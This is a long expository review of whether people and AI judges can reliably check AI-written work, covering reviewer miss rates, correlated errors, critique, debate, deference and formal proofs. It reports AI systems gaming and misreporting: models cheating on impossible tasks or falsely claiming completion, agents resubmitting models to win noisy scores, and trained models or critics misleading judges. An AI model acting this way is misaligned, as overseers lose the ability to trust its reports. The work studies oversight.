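Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. If training eliminates the errors they catch, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain. The model now makes 55% fewer errors, but if reviewers still catch the same share of each kind, the share of all errors they miss rises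 from 45% to 72%.

A higher miss rate after training means that reviewers who were reliable before the training may no longer be. It doesn't prove that the model has become worse or is trying to deceive anyone.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how assertiveness, a surface feature of text, affects raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, and in some cases gave them hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

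| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the reverse. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they missed roughly 79% of the errors in answers written in the usual style, 91% in the assertive answers and 43% in the cautious ones.

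The researchers' figures are rough because they checked 300 answers for factual errors, about 60 in each of five styles, so judging a few answers differently would noticeably change the last column. They were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't independent judges. But the gap between them and the crowdworkers is too large for a few disputed answers to explain.

The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Their pay typically came to more than £13 an hour, so they must typically have spent less than three minutes on each pair. Their general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer written for a different question, they marked more factual errors in it, although its facts hadn't changed.

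Assertive answers also got higher overall ratings, so training on ratings could make models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model in answers that people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two models differed in other ways. All the models are from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, though the crowdworkers' habits have probably changed less.

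### Does training on approval mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write their own tests and run the code.

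The team tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on ratings of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
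| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

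In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the program cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were never given the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

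Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model that could fit the full story, gave that story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Training on approval now made the model more truthful, raising its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human part of the study. The programming task had a milder form of the problem, since the program cut off about a third of the prompts. They would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect on that task.

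Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read it. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the trained model couldn't see the story either. Without the story, that model couldn't find the right answer, so it could only improve its score by sounding right.

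The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It does show that people approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to be persuasive but couldn't learn to be correct. Advanced models could end up in the same position on tasks that are too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of attempts, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Most real tasks are possible, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Difficult research may be closer to the impossible tasks, because nobody knows in advance whether the model can find an answer.

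### Questions, tests and pay

An overseer can question the model for hours or make it run another experiment, which a journal reviewer usually can't do. A company can also pay people to find faults, whereas journal reviewers are mostly unpaid.

Wen's raters had some of these advantages. Those in the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the programmers' bonuses ranged from $1 to $9. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but they still missed a larger share of the wrong ones. They tended to write simple tests, and the model had been rewarded for passing simple tests, so its wrong programs often passed everything they tried. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. Testing helps much less when the tests resemble those the model trained on.

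Asking an AI about its own work, which was impossible with SCIgen, can be surprisingly effective. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. They often skipped the hard parts and reported that they had finished. But when he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. This is one person's experience with models that newer ones have replaced, and an overseer has to know which question to ask.

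Questions are less useful when the model is arguing for a wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts choose between two statements about little-known science and technology. In one format, consultancy, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of the statements, whether true or false, and the judge could question it. The exchange didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions a likely reason from earlier experiments, in which human judges often judged wrongly because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

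In another group, two copies of Claude argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. It started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues had recruited many people with false beliefs about the topic. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but with about 90 people in the group, 58% isn't clearly better than guessing.

People can also ask a model to explain its answer, but this can backfire. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people with a stake in being right judged whether AI answers were correct. Explanations and records of the model's reasoning made them accept more answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation gave both the merits and the demerits of an answer, and much higher with another kind of explanation, which apparently gave only the merits. Asking for the case against an answer therefore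 seems worthwhile, and it takes little effort.

Checking individual facts should also help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which people or language models tried to persuade someone of an answer. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading but technically true statements and no outright falsehoods. Nearly all the misleading conversations contained an outright falsehood for a fact-checker to find. This may change if developers train models against fact-checkers, since that training would favor misleading statements that are technically true.

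These aids may also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. The overseers' success rate fell in all four as the system they oversaw became stronger.

### Approving AI-written safety research

AI developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The result is an estimated probability that the new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). People would have to decide whether to believe this estimate before deploying the model.

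Researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced model would misbehave in a dangerous situation, so they test it in safe ones and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in that judgement even if the agents doing the research are honest. Some may be unlike any mistakes that people make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. A reviewer could read the entire write-up and find nothing wrong.

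Bad papers in medicine or physics do limited harm if later experiments expose them. An error in a safety assessment may not become apparent until after the developer has deployed a dangerous model, so the same miss rate is much more serious here. Suppose that 5% of AI-written papers are unsound, and that reviewers miss 70% of those and approve all the sound ones. Only 3.6% of approved papers will then be unsound. Many fields could tolerate that rate, but a developer deciding whether to release a potentially catastrophic model might reasonably want a much lower one.

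Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors would occur, and they acknowledge that many current ones are fairly easy to catch. Greenblatt's experience somewhat supports their argument. He found that when work was hard to check, models were improving faster at making it look good than at making it good. He thought there was a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar ones to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work.

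Reviewers may also stop reading. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day. It quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels "far less motivated to read the paper properly" when a language model wrote it, because the model only aims for what is plausible. His suspicion is sensible, but an overseer who reads less carefully because of it and still has to approve the papers will let errors through, however good their judgement is.

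Better judgement doesn't help either if the person in charge ignores it, as seems to have happened at some of the journals that accepted John Bohannon's paper. A company with a product to release has at least as strong a reason to go ahead despite objections as a journal that charges authors. Experiments on raters can't detect this failure, because they end once the rater gives a verdict. To find out whether objections make a difference, someone has to record both the objections and what the company did next.

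Developers can at least measure how often their reviewers are fooled. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. Like the planted-error experiments at the medical journals, this would give a miss rate, in this case for the people and tools that a developer relies on. The selection calculation also suggests keeping some reviewers' ratings out of training. If the model has learned to get high ratings from every reviewer, none of them can check it independently.

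Peer review is a poor analogy when something other than a reader's opinion decides whether the work succeeded. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in other models. The researchers chose the tests in advance, so an agent couldn't succeed by writing a persuasive report. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people still had to decide whether the tests measured deception well enough to matter, and a persuasive report could mislead them about that.

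## Does adding a second checker help if both can be fooled the same way?

A second checker helps only with the bad texts that the first one misses. Suppose that one checker misses a share *p* of bad texts and another misses a share *q*. If their misses are independent, a share *pq* gets past both. But some faults are hard for everyone, so two checkers often miss the same ones. The correlation *r* between their misses measures this overlap, and the share that both miss is:

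P(both miss) = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

For two checkers that each miss 30% of bad texts, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Extra bad texts the second one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

When the miss rates are equal, the last column is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.6 removes 60% of the benefit. The correlation can also be negative, as it may have been for the older detectors and inattentive readers, which had opposite blind spots. A weaker second checker can add nothing even at a correlation well below 1. For example, a checker that misses 50% adds nothing to one that misses 30% once *r* reaches about 0.65, because at that point it misses everything the better one misses.

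A second checker also raises false alarms, at least if either checker can reject a text. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers are bad, and that each checker misses 30% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones:

| Checkers | Bad papers caught | Good papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | 95 |
| Two, independent | 45.5 | 180.5 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.6 | 39.2 | 129.2 |

The last row assumes that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses. Correlation then reduces the extra false alarms and the extra catches by the same proportion, and each additional bad paper caught comes with about eight more false alarms. An editor could avoid the extra false alarms by rejecting only papers that both checkers flag, but the miss rate would then rise to 51% for independent checkers and 38% for the correlated ones.

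### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

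Part of this agreement may be harmless. Models are more likely to give some wrong answers than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make the best models appear to share an error. But shared errors still cause problems when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

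Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, which makes them look very similar. The measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

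CAPA is 0 for independent models and higher for models that share more mistakes. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had higher CAPA scores, even between models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

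Two papers from 2026 report correlations that fit the formula above more directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers on a standard test called RewardBench. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both convert the average correlation among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

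*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| The same six and the five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |
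| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.18 |

The three strongest models came from different companies, yet pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the same correlation of 0.56 held when they reviewed papers, two checkers that each miss 30% of faults would both miss 20.8% of them. That is a rough guess, because choosing between two answers is a different task from finding a fault in a paper.

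Adding the small models to the six strong ones doubled the independent evidence but raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. A less accurate judge can contribute independent opinions and still make the group worse, so variety alone is a poor reason to add one.

In Kohli's test, all nine model judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. The test treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, and people disagreed about many items, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority opinions. But the shared errors also mean that unanimous approval from nine models can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

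Using a different kind of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model cut costs but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some shared errors may reflect unwritten habits of the human raters, since Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people on six of seven sets of graded work.

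Nobody has established why capable models make similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause, a kind of preference training, by applying it to three small models. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this training alone doesn't seem to explain the similarity.

The kind of error also matters, because a bad text gets through when both checkers miss it. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models marked solutions to problems. In 60–65% of the errors by the three best judges, the judge accepted a wrong answer.

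### Do people and models miss the same things?

There is some evidence that a person and a model make a better pair than two models. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people alone. That would be difficult if people and the chatbot made the same mistakes.

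*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct comparison. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in other models' answers, then used it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time.

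The gap suggests that a model finds some faults a second person would miss. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to, and reading the objection may have influenced the contractors. Committee members in the AAAI trial also often thought that people and the AI each caught things the other would miss.

These results don't give a value of *r* for a person and a model, which probably depends on the fault. A model may detect an insecure line of code that a tired person skips, while the person may notice that the whole project is pointless. They are more likely to both miss the faults in a text that looks good on the surface. Crowdworkers overrated confident answers, and AI judges tend to favour long ones. A long, confident text could therefore fool both, even if they rarely make the same mistake on plainer work.

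### Critique

In critique, one model points out specific faults in another's work and a person decides whether they are real. To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other versions of the critic, and ChatGPT, then wrote criticisms of the altered code. The contractors rated these criticisms, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write ones that would be rated highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a criticism had found it without relying on how convincing it sounded.

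CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On models' naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors were not the best programmers available, and the snippets were short, so the result is weak evidence about reviewing a large project.

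One example shows how a critique could help a reviewer avoid judging a program by its appearance. A user asked ChatGPT for a program that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's location began with those characters, which looks sensible. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could create a folder with a similar name. A reviewer can test this by trying "/safedir2", which passes the check because it begins with the same characters. The reviewer doesn't need to find the fault or judge how good the rest of the program looks.

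But CriticGPT also invented faults, much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues reduced the rate but still called it "quite high". Critics that listed more problems caught more of the real ones but also invented more. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, because they often deleted its comments. A person has to confirm each objection here, so a false alarm mostly wastes time and needn't cause a wrong rejection.

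A critic's objection helps much less when the reader can't judge it. If the critic says that a proof misuses a theorem the reader has never heard of, the reader still has to decide which of two confidently written texts sounds better.

### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. If one model makes a false claim, the other has a reason to point it out, and the judge can examine that claim without assessing the whole answer.

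*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, each debater argued for its assigned answer and could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that were genuine. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single model, a setup called consultancy.

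| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone consultant made them less accurate. This is the best argument for debate, because persuasive skill helped the correct side more when an opponent could reply.

The quotations may account for much of the success, because they gave judges some of the missing story in a form they could trust. Many tasks have no equivalent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using model judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate did better on all nine, but on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it was little or no better than letting the judge answer without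 help.

Later experiments give a clearer idea of when debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and another could agree or disagree with it. In three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without much change in false alarms. In the other two, it made no difference. The critics that helped were clearly better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their judges checked what they said. With only five pairs, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

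Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable in these tests. A single independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit, at a lower cost.

Debates that help human judges can make some language models less accurate. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after reading a debate, and they gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. An organisation that tests debate with people and then replaces them with a cheap model could lose the benefit without noticing.

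### When the critic learns to persuade

Most of these experiments used models not trained to win debates. Training could make them better at finding faults or better at fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems. They rewarded a model when a weaker model judged its solutions correct, and used the real answers only to measure the results.

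Without a critic, the model learned to satisfy the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that won when the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

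This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it somehow. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions improved, but the critic fooled the judge with false objections.

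A debate can also fail when neither side is trying to exploit the judge's habits. Suppose a model defends a wrong answer with an argument of 200 steps, one of which is flawed. If its opponent can name the flawed step, the judge has to check only that one. But the opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. If it picks a step at random, its chance of being right is 1 in 200, and even a judge with time to check 20 steps would find the flaw only 10% of the time. The steps the judge checks will probably all be sound, which makes the argument seem stronger.

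Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate in 2025 to reduce the risk, but the experiments described here used simpler formats. These experiments also used mostly short questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about arguments too long for anyone to check.

### When people defer to the machine

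Both critique and debate need a judge who examines the objections. People may instead accept what an automated adviser tells them, a tendency called automation bias. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, can encourage this tendency. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when a lone model chose which answer to argue for, its argument was equally convincing to model judges whether the answer was right or wrong.

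People can also abandon correct beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Among those who held mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a lone adviser disagreed with their first answer. After a debate, accuracy among people with these views rose from 64.2% to 71.1%.

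An opposing critic doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge may defer to it. In the two pairs of models where debate made no difference, the judges checked answers much less often once a critic had given an opinion. CriticGPT's users corrected it fairly often, but they more commonly kept or deleted its comments than added their own. A person who works this way may catch the critic's false alarms but still miss the same errors it does.

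Deference can create correlation between checkers that had none. Suppose that a person and a model each miss 30% of bad texts, independently, but the person copies the model's verdict in a share *d* of cases. The chance that both miss a bad text is then:

0.3 × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.3) = 0.09 + 0.21*d*

This is the formula for two correlated checkers with *r* = *d*. If the person defers half the time, the joint miss rate rises from 9% to 19.5%, the same as for two checkers with a correlation of 0.5, even though these two have completely different blind spots.

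The same thing can happen between models. Carro and colleagues gave panels of seven model judges opposing beliefs about a topic and let them discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion did more good than harm. Among people, discussion after a debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time.

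An organisation can limit deference by having people record a verdict before they see the machine's. They can then go through the machine's objections one at a time and change their verdict if an objection is correct. This takes longer than starting from the machine's list, but it preserves whatever independence the two checkers had and still gives the person specific claims to test.

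## Which checks do not depend on how a text reads?

Polished writing can mislead two checkers, whether people or models, if both judge a text by reading it. Other checks avoid this problem because their results depend on something outside the text, such as a library catalogue, a data file or the author's answers to questions. But each tests something narrower than whether the work is sound, so bad work can still pass.

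### References

The easiest check is to confirm that every cited work exists. A program can do most of this, as ICLR's did in 2026, and people then look into the references it can't find. The check has become more useful as invented references have spread. Columbia University researchers audited biomedical papers in the free archive PubMed Central. The share with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 per 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

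Passing this check is weak evidence of quality. More than 99% of the papers in that audit would pass, and so would a SCIgen paper if someone replaced its whole bibliography with genuine references.

A stronger check is to open each cited work and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. At six minutes each, 50 references would take five hours, so most reviewers would have to sample. If 10 of the 50 don't support the claims attached to them, a reviewer who spends an hour opening 10 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one reference is bad, the chance is 20%.

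Authors could make this much less work by quoting the passage they rely on for each main claim. A program can confirm that the quotation is genuine, as in the debate experiments with science-fiction stories, and the reviewer then only has to compare the claim with the quotation. Authors can still quote out of context, or describe other people's work accurately and invent their own results.

### Results

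To check results, someone can rerun a paper's code, recompute the figures from the raw data, or repeat the whole experiment. Rerunning code may take minutes or weeks of computing, but it needs little judgement and tests very little. Rerunning the code behind the AI Scientist's workshop paper would presumably have produced much the same numbers, because the overlap between training and test data was in the code. Someone would have had to read the code to find the fault.

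A program can do the recomputing if the organiser plans for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents tried to reduce problems such as deception in other models. Each agent handed over the model it had trained, and a separate program, not the agent, ran the tests and calculated the score. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to one further set of tests. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, so the team could score even methods that sounded unpromising.

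The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program then combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares and takes the *n*th root. A method that achieves 60%, 60% and 0% on three tests has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't make up for failing one test by doing well on the others.

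The team still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model in case random variation gave it a higher score, and one of these resubmissions reached the top three for its problem. Repetition works against any noisy test. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing once, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once in 20 tries. Testing the winner once more on fresh questions brings the chance of a lucky pass back to 5%.

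People do the same thing when they try one analysis after another until something looks significant, which researchers call p-hacking. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before they have the data. For studies that use a language model to label data, *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), by the editors of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), recommends preregistering the analysis for the next model to come out, because nobody can try out analyses on a model that doesn't exist yet.

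None of this shows that the data are real. In August 2026 Data Colada, a blog that examines behavioural research, reported what it called evidence of fraud in an influential 2002 study of deadlines and procrastination. A later post discusses spreadsheets containing the data needed to reproduce the published results. So a data file can match a paper even when the study is in serious doubt. Another team had also repeated one of the experiments and failed to get the original result. Repeating an experiment doesn't depend on the old data, but this replication came 24 years after the study. A replication can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a difference between the two groups of participants.

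### Proofs

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from earlier steps or from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The proof has to be in a formal language, and the checker ignores any prose around it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

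Proof checkers such as Lean allow people to rely on proofs that nobody could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude's has 13 million lines, which would take someone about 18 years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line. A mathematician who trusts Lean only has to check that the short formal statement at the end matches Fermat's theorem.

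Stating what a computer program should do is usually much harder. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. No proof checker can detect this omission, because the formal statement is its only information about what the programmer wanted.

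Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest recent example. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs cover 239 test programs that use the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 megabytes, each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is a far stronger guarantee than ordinary testing can give, because testing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. But a program that displayed the wrong picture when it opened an image file could still meet this guarantee.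 The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of a processor and the Linux operating system, and a real machine might behave differently.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop talking about "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been proved. He thinks the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker need outside review, but the proofs themselves do not. He approves of proving properties of compiled code, as Anthropic did, because then nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

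Keles also explains why the label "formally verified" used to mean more. Researchers' reputations depended heavily on the quality of their verification work, so people assumed they hadn't just proved something trivial. The best-known projects also went through extensive peer review, though even they had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of software with that label about a thousandfold, which makes those safeguards harder to rely on.

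Lean accepts anything an author declares as an axiom, so a proof can pass every step and still depend on a false axiom. Someone therefore has to go through what the proof assumes. An audit on the website of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, did this for the Lean proofs of a system called SP1. It lists the proofs' assumptions, including the correctness of Lean's core, of a translation of the processor's official specification and of certain lookup tables. Auditing such a list takes expertise, but the list is much shorter than the proof.

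A proof can also be about something other than the real code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a team proved that the balance checks in a blockchain program worked. The team first proved this for a simplified model of the checks, and only later proved that the real code was equivalent to the model. Before any code existed, the team found a bug in the design document while trying to write the proof.

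The same team found that AI models often missed bugs in an ordinary review but found them when asked to write a proof, according to a summary in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). This is one company's experience, without a count, but it is plausible because someone writing a proof gets stuck on a wrong step, even if it looks fine enough for a reviewer to skip.

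### Asking the authors

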